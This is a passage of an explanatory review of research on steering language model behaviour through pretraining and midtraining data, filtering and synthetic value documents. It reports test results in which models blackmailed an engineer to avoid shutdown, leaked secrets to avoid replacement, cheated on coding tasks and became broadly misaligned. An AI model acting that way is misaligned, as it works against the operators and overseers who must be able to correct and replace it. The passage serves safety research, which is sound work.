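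### Results before and after post-training

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. For the post-training results, each model had a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model, matching documents | Base model, no matching documents | After post-training, matching documents | After post-training, no matching documents |
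|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI systems in high-stakes situations, so it presumably relied on what it knew about people and fictional characters. The model given good examples had read about what AI systems did in such situations and why.

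The documents came from the test questions, so the drop from 45 to 9 percent could partly reflect familiarity with particular scenarios. Such familiarity can't explain the drop from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format and on similar themes, so even the textbook questions are fairly close to the training documents.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. They raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent on one set of questions and made no difference on the other. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and their error bars reflect only changes in the wording and order of the questions. Two training runs on the same text would also differ somewhat by chance, which could explain a gap of 6 points but is very unlikely to explain one of 36.

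The model with good examples still did best after post-training, at 9 percent compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples ended at 21 percent, better than the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later.

Other results complicate this explanation. When the researchers added the bad examples only in midtraining or just after it, the models ended post-training at 42 and 43 percent, worse than the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad examples throughout also started to improve early in midtraining, before post-training, while bad examples still made up the same share of its text. Tice and colleagues could not explain this, and without repeat runs no one knows whether it would happen again.

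The unfiltered model was also a fairly weak baseline. Tice and colleagues took the questions that had matching synthetic documents and gave them to other open models of about the same size that had not been trained on those documents. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action 8 percent of the time and Olmo 3 chose it 13 percent of the time. Ordinary training can therefore produce scores on this test close to those of the model trained with good examples. The experiment shows that the added text changed behaviour, but not that developers need such text to get good behaviour.

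### Timing and cost

To avoid a new pretraining run, Tice and colleagues also tried training an unfiltered model on good examples later. They trained one version on 500 million tokens of these examples during midtraining, and another on the same amount in a short extra stage at the end, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text.

Adding the good examples later in training had a stronger effect before post-training. At that stage, on the questions with matching documents, the model trained on the examples throughout made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the model given them in midtraining and 1 percent for the model given them at the end. After post-training, and without a system prompt, the rates were 13, 24 and 15 percent. Adding the examples at the end therefore worked almost as well as adding them throughout and took less than a tenth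 as much text, which makes the method practical for a developer who already has a base model.

The added text may also have made the models slightly less capable. On seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the unfiltered model averaged 49 percent, while the three models trained on good examples averaged between 45 and 47 percent. The model trained on them throughout lost 11 points on both easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning, but almost nothing on general knowledge. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there was only one run of each model. Tice and colleagues consider the loss minor, but it could matter to a company that competes on such tests.

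### How far the effect reaches

Tice and colleagues also tried classic fiction rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this worked far less well than the documents based on the test scenarios. One possible reason is that much of a story's text is plot and scenery. Another is that a small model cannot apply the example of a loyal companion to a decision about, say, copying itself to another server. If the second is right, good examples may help only in situations close to those they describe.

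In March 2026, OpenAI tested this on a more capable model, similar to its 2025 reasoning model o4-mini (*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*). It trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents from the earlier study and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and left a third copy without either. All three then went through post-training that included reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide any effect of the documents.

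On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three chose well much more often than the earlier models had. The order did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversations, including ones chosen because they tend to draw out deception, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents. On tasks such as coding problems that could only be passed by cheating, the models' average scores did not differ significantly.

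OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, helping it learn good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more than how the AI in them behaved. The researchers used only one kind of document, added it only after pretraining, and say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, this is the closest published test to how companies build assistants, and the documents had little benefit outside the situations they described.

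Tice and several of his co-authors work at Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England. The organisation now says the method is not a "one-size-fits-all solution" under commercial post-training, citing replications in which models became less aligned during reinforcement learning. It has largely moved from full pretraining to midtraining, which lets it work with larger models, and is testing how well different starting points survive reinforcement learning. It also says leading AI companies already use such techniques.

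Pretraining may also matter more in larger models. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, cites a study by Ji and colleagues in which models drifted back towards the tendencies they had learned in pretraining, and larger models drifted more. Tice and colleagues looked for this drift by training their finished models further on Python code and multiple-choice questions, but did not find it. The models mostly kept the level of misalignment they had after post-training. This result is encouraging for developers who want post-training to last, but it weakens one argument for intervening during pretraining.

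Good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to give harmful medical advice may start praising dictators. Tice and colleagues trained their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. After the financial training, the model previously trained on good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

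Some of the same researchers later wrote documents to address this problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens about AI systems that behave badly only when this word applies. They then trained it on risky advice with the word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word. In a 120-billion-parameter model, the rate of broad misalignment was 17 percent, compared with 41 percent for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. The method was unreliable in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method, which only adds an instruction to misbehave during training on the risky advice, worked as well or better.

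### Toxic text and later correction

Developers filter insults and hate speech more often than they filter writing about AI, and researchers have studied the effects for longer. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering out toxic pages made a model produce less toxic text but also made it worse at recognising toxicity. A model needs that ability to moderate a forum or to notice that its own draft is offensive. They also found that removing low-quality pages increased toxic output, so training on well-written pages does not necessarily make a model polite.

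Li and colleagues asked how this loss affects later correction. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, the web dataset filtered with a list of "bad words", and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of the text. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, any harm could not come from having less clean text. They trained two models on each mixture.

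They expected toxic text to help because of how models represent concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in a space of numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measured the overlap, or entanglement, of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, and the maximum is taken over all other concepts $j$. A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to every other, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for informal speech. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from informal speech, which may make it stiff as well as polite.

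In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of the rare features reduced the difference. The evidence from larger models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' internal activity, and the classifiers were slightly more accurate for a model whose training data included 4chan posts.

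Li and colleagues tested whether adding 4chan posts to the training data made toxicity easier to remove. Without correction, the posts made the models more toxic. On a scale from 0 to 100, average toxicity on one set of prompts was 41 for the model trained only on C4 and 50 for the one trained with 10 percent 4chan text. The researchers then steered the models, shifting their internal activity away from toxicity during text generation. Weak steering lowered the scores to 36 for the C4 model and 16 for the 4chan model, and both still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's score to 3 but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The benefit of adding 4chan text was greatest at 10 percent and declined above that.

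The benefit depended heavily on the method of correction. Training on example conversations brought both models to about 38 or 39, so the 4chan text made almost no difference. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left the C4 model at 39 and the 4chan model at 27. Commercial developers use both kinds of training, often with much more data, and these results do not show how much of the difference would remain afterward.

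Li and colleagues trained small models on about 20 billion tokens of text, and they say developers should find the right share of toxic text by experiment. C4 is also unusually clean, so even the model trained without 4chan posts is not representative of models trained on ordinary web text. The results are a reason not to filter out every offensive page, but a weaker reason to add more to a corpus that already contains some.

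### Removing technical knowledge

Making a model easier to correct is less useful if the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards with further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the pretraining text could protect such models more lastingly, by keeping them from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon.

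They used models of the same size as those in the study of writing about AI, which later used their unfiltered model as its starting point. Their filter had two stages. A word list flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, and a classifier then decided which of those to remove. The list flagged only about 8 percent of the pretraining documents for the classifier to check, so filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

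The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they removed questions that models could answer with such tricks. On a harder version, in which models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

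The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They withstood 10,000 steps of this training. Previous safeguards, applied after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers included one in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could find some of the missing facts. A further safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous biology, stopped models from using the passage if they had not been trained further. No combination of safeguards withstood both extra training and a supplied passage. The questions also tested only factual recall in fairly small models, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains.

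O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding text, using a language model to rewrite biology papers with false information in the hope that a model trained on them would learn the wrong facts. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and the false papers often raised scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. They also think the papers contradicted one another too much to teach a consistent false belief.

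### Why knowledge and attitudes respond differently

The two experiments on models of this size had opposite results. Adding text worked much better than removing it for the behaviour of AI systems, but for biology, removing text worked and adding it failed. The difference probably comes from what the developers were trying to change.

A laboratory method depends on specific facts that a model can't easily work out from the rest of its training text. Relatively few documents contain these facts, and most of those documents use distinctive words. A model can learn a willingness to deceive from many more sources. Novels, court reports and histories are full of people who lie to keep power, and a model trained without them would know very little about people. So even if a filter removes stories about deceptive machines, the model can still learn deception from stories about people.

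The two tasks also differ in whether removing text is enough. If filtering leaves a model with no knowledge of a virus, it answers questions about the virus incorrectly, which is what the developer wants. But a model trained without text about AI systems under threat of shutdown must still respond in some way when it faces that threat, and its response then depends on whatever else it has learned. Adding examples of good behavior gives it a pattern to follow.

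Avoiding bad behaviour often requires recognising it. A model trained on text without insults may repeat one without detecting that it is an insult. The same is true to some extent of technical knowledge, since a model trained without dangerous biology may not recognise that a user's passage is dangerous. Removing technical text is therefore more useful against someone who wants the model to supply the facts than against someone who already has them and wants help applying them.

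Tice and colleagues say that filtering may still be useful for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when it is being watched. These accounts consist of specific facts in a fairly small number of documents, so filtering them has a better chance of working than filtering attitudes about AI.

### Can a corpus of trillions of tokens be cleaned?

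Computing power is not the main obstacle to filtering the tens of trillions of tokens that the largest companies train on, though critics of filtering argue that no one can clean that much text. Filtering for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, for models that each trained on 550 billion tokens. At that rate, the same chips could filter 30 trillion tokens in about 80 days, and a large company has many more chips.

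Even an accurate filter can miss a lot of unwanted text. If 1 percent of a 30-trillion-token corpus is unwanted, a filter that catches 99 percent of it still leaves 3 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues raised a base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 67 percent by adding just 500 million tokens of bad examples during midtraining. Those documents were written for the test and made up about 1 percent of the midtraining text, so 3 billion tokens scattered through a much larger corpus would probably have much less effect. A stricter filter would miss less but also remove more harmless text. Accurate filtering is difficult because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, harm depends on context and web text comes in many languages.

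Adding text avoids much of this problem. Tice and colleagues added good examples with and without filtering. The base models chose the misaligned action 4 percent of the time with filtering and 9 percent without it. After post-training, with the system prompt, the rates were 7 and 9 percent, respectively. They concluded that the gain was too small to justify the effort of filtering and the risk of losing useful text.

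Writing the documents is also cheap. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens, so filling 1 percent of a 30-trillion-token corpus would cost about $150,000 at that price. No one yet knows whether the amount of text required grows with the corpus, so a developer might need far less.

Someone still has to check the new text. At the average length in the study, 300 billion tokens would be about 400 million documents, far too many for people to read. Checking documents one at a time might not be enough anyway. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on examples appropriate in their own setting, then applied the same behaviour in settings where it was wrong. On questions about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4 percent to between 29 and 51 percent. Such text may have a weaker effect as a small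 share of a large pretraining corpus than it did in fine-tuning, but the result means that a developer has to test the trained model as well as check the documents.

Adding text also requires developers to decide what good behaviour is. *Positive Alignment* supports adding text that encourages people to thrive, but warns against relying on the views of one group, such as AI researchers in San Francisco. Few people would object to documents that teach a model not to deceive its developers. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the same approach to compassion for animals, and people disagree much more about how much weight a model should give it.

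## Writing new text to teach chosen values

The web has few documents about AI behaving well, so developers who want to train on them have to create them. Usually, the developer states the values it wants in a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. A language model then writes articles and stories based on that document, and the developer trains another model on them. Tice and colleagues added such text both during pretraining and later, but most work since then has added it between pretraining and post-training, where repeating an attempt takes less compute.

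### How a developer commissions a corpus

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes many of the instructions Anthropic uses to generate these documents. To keep the documents varied, Claude first lists about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divides them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It drafts several documents for each subtype with the constitution in its context. A fresh copy of Claude reviews and rewrites every draft, and a last step scores the results and discards those that conflict with the constitution.

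The instructions forbid dates, links and named experts, because Claude would have to invent them and the trained model might learn them as facts. They also forbid common names such as Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition. Some documents should be neutral or critical about the constitution, but any quotation from Claude must agree with it.

Anthropic got the best results from documents that imitate ordinary web text, or that discuss the constitution the way a student might discuss their own country's constitution. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than the same material rewritten as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is because models already learn facts from documents, whereas unfamiliar facts in a chat may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

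Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts to use the method on Gemini 3 Flash, in which the documents often damaged the model's other abilities. Results improved after the team began deciding, before writing each document, which trait it should show, what action would show it, and how a reader would learn the reason for the action.

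### Two explanations for the same preferences

Example conversations show a model what to do, but they usually fit more than one explanation of why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer these cheeses because they are cheap, because they are American, or for no deeper reason.

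Before this fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. The published samples from *Model Spec Midtraining* include a review, presented as Llama's, of a Monterey Jack from a family-owned creamery in California. After the fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions.

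Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, with weaker results. Documents praising America might make a model more pro-America whatever training follows. The more interesting claim is that they change what the model learns from the cheese conversations. To isolate this second effect, they calculated

$$\Delta = (T_{11} - T_{10}) - (T_{01} - T_{00})$$

where $T$ measures how strongly a model shows the trait. The first subscript is 1 if the model trained on the documents and 0 if it did not, and the second does the same for the cheese conversations. Suppose the conversations raise the share of pro-America answers from 50 to 62 percent in a model that had the documents, and from 30 to 32 percent in one that did not. Then $\Delta$ is 10 points.

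Testing six models on two values gave twelve estimates of the effect. Six were clearly above zero, one was barely above zero, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for America but not for affordability. Chance may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, because Baines and colleagues trained each model once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four training runs. Baines and colleagues also had to reconstruct some of the materials. The cheese experiment shows that documents can steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but a developer could not rely on them to do so.

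### From cheese to sabotage

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The researchers wrote a specification that draws partly on Buddhist thought about impermanence. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a system with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. They trained the model first on documents based on this specification, then on simple example conversations with written-out reasoning, none of which involved running a company's email.

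The table shows how often two open models misbehaved, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction training only | 68 | 54 |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then the example conversations | 5 | 7 |

This result has held up better than the one about cheese. Baines and colleagues tested the published models again and got 3 and 11 percent for the combined method. In their own version of the Qwen2.5 model, replacing 2 percent of the good example answers with answers that broke the specification raised misbehaviour from 6 to 31 percent. Replacing 20 percent raised it to 67 percent, about where the model had started. Without the documents, replacing only 2 percent raised it to 65 percent. The documents therefore gave some protection against bad examples, but a developer would still need to keep such examples rare.

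Documents also reduce the number of conversations a developer needs. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Without the documents, Qwen3 needed about ten times as many conversations with reasoning to match the combined method. But the largest sets of those conversations brought misbehaviour close to zero without any documents. A harder test might still show a difference, but if it doesn't, a company that can afford very large amounts of reasoning-based fine-tuning may gain little from the documents.

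The wording of the specification also affects how the model behaves. Li and colleagues began with five bare rules and wrote two longer versions of equal length, one explaining the reasons for each rule and the other dividing each rule into many narrower ones. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing one fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. With the bare rules, the rate of this fault was 20 percent in Qwen2.5 and 6 percent in Qwen3. Explanations lowered the rates to 2 and 0 percent, and narrower rules lowered them to 12 and 2 percent.

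Explanations work less well without examples. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, two of the charter's seven clauses never affected a decision in the fine-tuning data. A 110-billion-parameter model followed those two clauses 53 percent of the time if it had trained on documents about the charter, compared with 19 percent otherwise. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the clauses instead of showing dispatchers applying them.

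### Anthropic's account of blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They think it happened largely because nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a job to do. In this unfamiliar situation, they argue, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to the behavior that pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in such a story. Two other possible causes are that the safety training rewarded something it should not have and that training in other skills had a bad side effect.

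They found some support for this by changing the AI's name. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the Claude character more than it had changed how the model expected AIs in general to behave.

If expectations from pretraining are the problem, new stories should help. The researchers gave a base model the constitution and had it write fiction about an AI that follows it. Training on just 14 million tokens of these stories, which were not specifically about blackmail, reduced misbehaviour significantly. Tice and colleagues had much less success with their rewritten classic novels.

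A much larger corpus, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with up to 350 million tokens, the rate kept falling as the corpus grew. One set of about 12,000 stories described a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding this set reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, though the researchers do not know whether just any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

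Their clearest evidence that reasons matter comes from chat data. They first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declines to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A far smaller set of transcripts, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well, even though that AI faces no temptation itself.

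Kutasov and colleagues then trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout. This was a mild test, since the later training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. When OpenAI trained a model on a different set of documents and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, little of the documents' effect remained in realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

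Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It changed other parts of its safety training at the same time, so the better behaviour of those models is weak evidence that the documents themselves had an effect.

### Teaching concern for animals

People who agree that cruelty to animals is wrong still disagree about farming, hunting and medical research. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small model on about 2,500 documents that linked animal welfare to good outcomes in many fields. They trained a second model on questions paired with compassionate answers, and tested both with 26 questions about situations involving animals.

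The model trained on documents scored 76.8 percent and the other 40.4 percent. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction training, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, too close to distinguish. The documents contained about 5.1 million tokens, compared with 0.2 million for the other model, so the initial gap may be due more to the amount of text than to its format. Commercial post-training uses far more than 5,000 examples, though a company could also use many more documents.

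Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. Most readers would welcome this side effect, but teaching a different value might have side effects the developer does not want.

The documents present concern for animals as something competent institutions naturally practise, and cite research in support. They avoid saying that anyone ought to care about animals. One template reports a Berkeley finding that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, then adds that another institution, which software picked from a prepared list, has confirmed a related claim. Brazilek and Tidmarsh say such appeals to authority were especially effective. Anthropic's instructions forbid invented experts, so they would have ruled out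 these appeals.

The test also favours one position in an unresolved moral dispute, so a high score measures agreement with that position. A model loses marks if it suggests that some animals deserve less care because of their species or how people use them. Many thoughtful people believe this, for instance when they give more weight to a chimpanzee than to a shrimp. Brazilek and Tidmarsh recognise that others could use the technique for worse ends, and call for audits, disclosure and a process in which many parties choose the values.

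### Textbook approval in Texas and Japan

School authorities already have such processes for textbooks, and the disputes over them show what formal review can achieve.

In Texas, an elected board of 15 members sets standards for what pupils must learn, and publishers write books to match. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Why Texas' Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences* that publishers follow the state closely because only one other state has more students. In 2010, professional educators drafted new social studies standards, and a conservative group on the board then added more than 100 amendments, as Baptist News Global reported. Khan (2010) writes in *Politics of Education* that the board adopted the amended standards by nine votes to five. The board moved the standards towards the centre in 2018. In 2022, conservatives opposed a draft with more about racial injustice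 and LGBTQ history, and the board postponed the revision.

The latest revision began with a teaching framework that passed eight to seven in September 2025 (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The board adopted standards for younger pupils in June 2026 and for high schools on 4 September. Supporters say the standards describe Christianity's real influence on American history without preaching. Critics object most strongly to the treatment of Islam. Pupils will have to explain its early history in terms of "brutal" military campaigns, slavery and the capture of women.

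At least three board-appointed experts advised against that description, according to Edison (2026) in *Texas board OKs anti-Islamic rewrite of Texas social studies*. One of them, the philosopher Robert Koons, said most nonreligious scholars considered the description's source "not very reliable". A Republican member proposed deleting "brutal" because the standards do not describe other military campaigns that way. The board rejected the proposal by eight votes to four and approved the standards as a whole by the same margin, according to Mower in *Social studies rewrite approved*. The standards take effect in 2030.

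Texas had expert advice, hours of public testimony and recorded votes, but the majority still adopted a description its own experts doubted. This process did let the public see which sentence was in dispute, who objected and who voted for it.

In Japan, private publishers write the textbooks, and the education ministry checks each manuscript and can demand changes before schools may use it. The historian Saburo Ienaga sued the government in 1965, 1967 and 1984 over its treatment of his high school textbook on Japanese history. A Tokyo court ruled for him in one of the cases in 1970, but he eventually lost it on appeal. In 1993, the Supreme Court held that textbook authorisation was not censorship, partly because an author could still sell a rejected textbook as an ordinary book.

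Ienaga won a limited victory in August 1997, 32 years after his first lawsuit. The Supreme Court again upheld the system, but found that the ministry had acted unlawfully when it made him remove a passage on Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that experimented on prisoners in China. The court rejected the ministry's argument that scholars had not yet studied the subject well enough for a textbook, and raised his total award to 400,000 yen.

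That ruling depended on a record of what the ministry had asked him to remove. A commissioned corpus usually leaves no such public record, because the company replaces drafts with rewritten versions before outsiders can read them. The court's argument about ordinary books is also weaker when applied to a corpus, because a chatbot's user cannot choose a version of the same model trained on the rejected documents.

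### What review a commissioned corpus should get

Language models now do much of the reviewing. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes a corpus based on Claude's constitution that Claude Opus 5 alone wrote, rewrote and scored. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude models wrote the documents and the training questions, and another Claude model graded the answers during reinforcement learning. Review by models is quick and probably catches most careless errors. But models from one company may all miss the same kind of error, and then no stage of review will catch it.

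Reviewers should start with the statement of values and the writing instructions, because these determine everything else and are short enough to read. Claude's constitution is about 34,000 tokens long, and a committee could debate it line by line, as the Texas board debates its standards. The instructions deserve the same attention. In the animal study, a template called for citing made-up findings, and a reviewer could have spotted this without reading any of the documents.

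Reviewers should also read a random sample of the finished documents. They should include people who reject the value being taught, since a livestock farmer would notice different faults in the animal documents than a vegetarian would. Specialists should check factual claims before training, because a developer cannot correct a trained model by replacing pages, as a curriculum publisher can. Even correcting a curriculum can be expensive. Texas plans to spend over $8 million correcting more than 4,000 errors in the first release of its state-provided reading curriculum, according to Schwartz.

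Some faults are visible only in the corpus as a whole. Google DeepMind trained a model on conversations in which the assistant reasonably asks for clarification, and the model began asking for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". The team then built software that finds and counts patterns across many documents. It found numerous stories in which someone criticises Gemini, then suddenly realises and admits that Gemini was right. The team now screens these out, along with unsupported praise, which the team labels propaganda. Critics of the Texas standards similarly complained that Islam appears only in connection with conflict or slavery, a pattern that a reviewer approving one sentence at a time would miss.

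A second corpus can help show whether the values in the first one caused a model's improvement. *Constitutional adapters* used the same process to produce documents from a fictional handbook on careful work, which has chapters on thoroughness and mistakes but nothing about ethics or AI. If a model trained on those documents improves just as much, the improvement did not come from the values.

The final check has to test behaviour, because a model can learn to recite a value without acting on it. After a few examples favouring profit, Baines and colleagues' shipping models still endorsed the charter in conversation but mostly chose the cheaper crew. In a version with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then broke it.

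### Reasons and indoctrination

Anthropic says it wants to teach Claude why some actions are better than others, which sounds more like education than indoctrination. Philosophers of education disagree about what separates the two. Some point to the teacher's intention or method, others to the content, and others to the outcome, especially whether the pupil can still change their mind when given good reasons.

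Method is a poor test of whether a language model has been indoctrinated, because all pretraining would count as indoctrination, including pretraining on an unfiltered copy of the web. A pupil can question a teacher or read another book, but training adjusts a model to every document it receives.

Training can evidently attach a behaviour to a bad reason as well as a good one. In the cheese experiment, Li and colleagues made up both explanations, and each worked on the copy of the model that received it. Stating reasons also helps people outside the company, because a critic can dispute a claim such as that an AI should accept replacement because its own judgement may be faulty. It is much harder to argue with many documents that merely associate a view with respected institutions.

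The outcome is easier to test. A developer can ask the trained model for the best argument against the value, or change a situation so that the usual reason no longer applies, in which case a model that has learned the reason should answer differently. The animal study included a small test of this kind, with questions about things that resemble animals but clearly cannot feel. Both models answered correctly, so they had learned something more specific than expressing concern whenever a question sounds like it's about an animal.

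But developers do not want every value to be open to argument. A model would be dangerous if anyone with a clever argument could persuade it to sabotage its replacement. The main advantage Li and colleagues measured for explained rules over narrower ones was that models less often reasoned their way around them. For rules like the one against sabotage, the developer deliberately makes the model hard to persuade, so reviewers, rather than the model, have to examine the reasons and raise any objections before training begins.

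## Keeping objectionable text and annotating it

Some AI researchers now keep hateful pages in pretraining text and add notes to them, as editors and archivists often do. Removing such a page takes away whatever a model might have learned from it, and replacing it with new text loses the record of what someone wrote.

### Critical editions and warning labels

The state of Bavaria held the copyright to *Mein Kampf* until the end of 2015, 70 years after Hitler's death, and used it to stop German publishers from reprinting the book. In January 2016, the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published a critical edition of almost 2,000 pages, with more than 3,500 notes by historians. The notes, printed around Hitler's text, trace his ideas to their sources, correct false claims and describe what his government later did.

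Bavaria at first backed the project but withdrew its support in 2013. Charlotte Knobloch, a Holocaust survivor who leads Munich's Jewish community, opposed any new edition because she feared it would help spread the book's ideas. The institute's director, Andreas Wirsching, thought it would be irresponsible to let the text circulate without commentary. The edition sold about 85,000 copies in its first year. These sales are evidence of strong interest, but they don't measure how the notes affected readers' opinions.

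Archives rarely have the staff to annotate individual documents, so many publish a general statement instead. In 2021, the US National Archives put an alert about harmful language at the top of its online catalogue, with a link to a statement explaining that some historical records express racist or otherwise offensive views. The alert appeared above every record, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about the particular record they were viewing. It also appeared above the Constitution, and critics took it as a judgement on that document.

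Since 1951, the American Library Association has objected to labels meant to prejudice readers' attitudes, though it accepts neutral ones that help readers find things, such as a sticker for detective stories. It calls prejudicial labelling a censor's tool because people who use it assume that readers need direction in making up their minds. Defenders of labels reply that context is information too, and that readers can't judge a claim well without knowing where it comes from.

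The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of annotation. A "harmful" sticker gives a verdict without reasons, while a historian's note gives evidence that a reader can check and dispute. The association's objection, like Asheim's trust in readers, doesn't apply well to pretraining. It applies better to the people who later use the model, because they receive the annotator's judgements without seeing the notes.

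### From "model raising" to notes in the corpus

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) compared pretraining to a child's upbringing. They argued that developers let a model absorb the attitudes of countless authors and then add values as a thin layer on top. They proposed instead presenting the corpus as the experience of a single "I". *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with the "I" mentioning that it is reading *Moby Dick* today. The "I" would also talk with teachers and relatives, read simple material before difficult material, and hold a consistent set of values from the first token.

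Aydin and colleagues proposed this but had not trained a model. They acknowledged that a developer would have to choose values before training, and that the resulting base model might be harder to adapt to other purposes. They also expected existing models to do the rewriting, since no group of people could rewrite a whole corpus.

Three of them later worked on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, published in August 2026, which tests a more modest version. It adds short notes to about 10 percent of the documents and otherwise leaves the text and its order unchanged.

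A classifier first scored about 500 million documents, or 500 billion tokens, from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful. The researchers treated scores of 3 and above as harmful, which covered 5.5 percent of the tokens. They added an equal amount of randomly chosen lower-scoring text so that the notes would not appear only beside harmful text. The two sets together contained 51.4 million documents.

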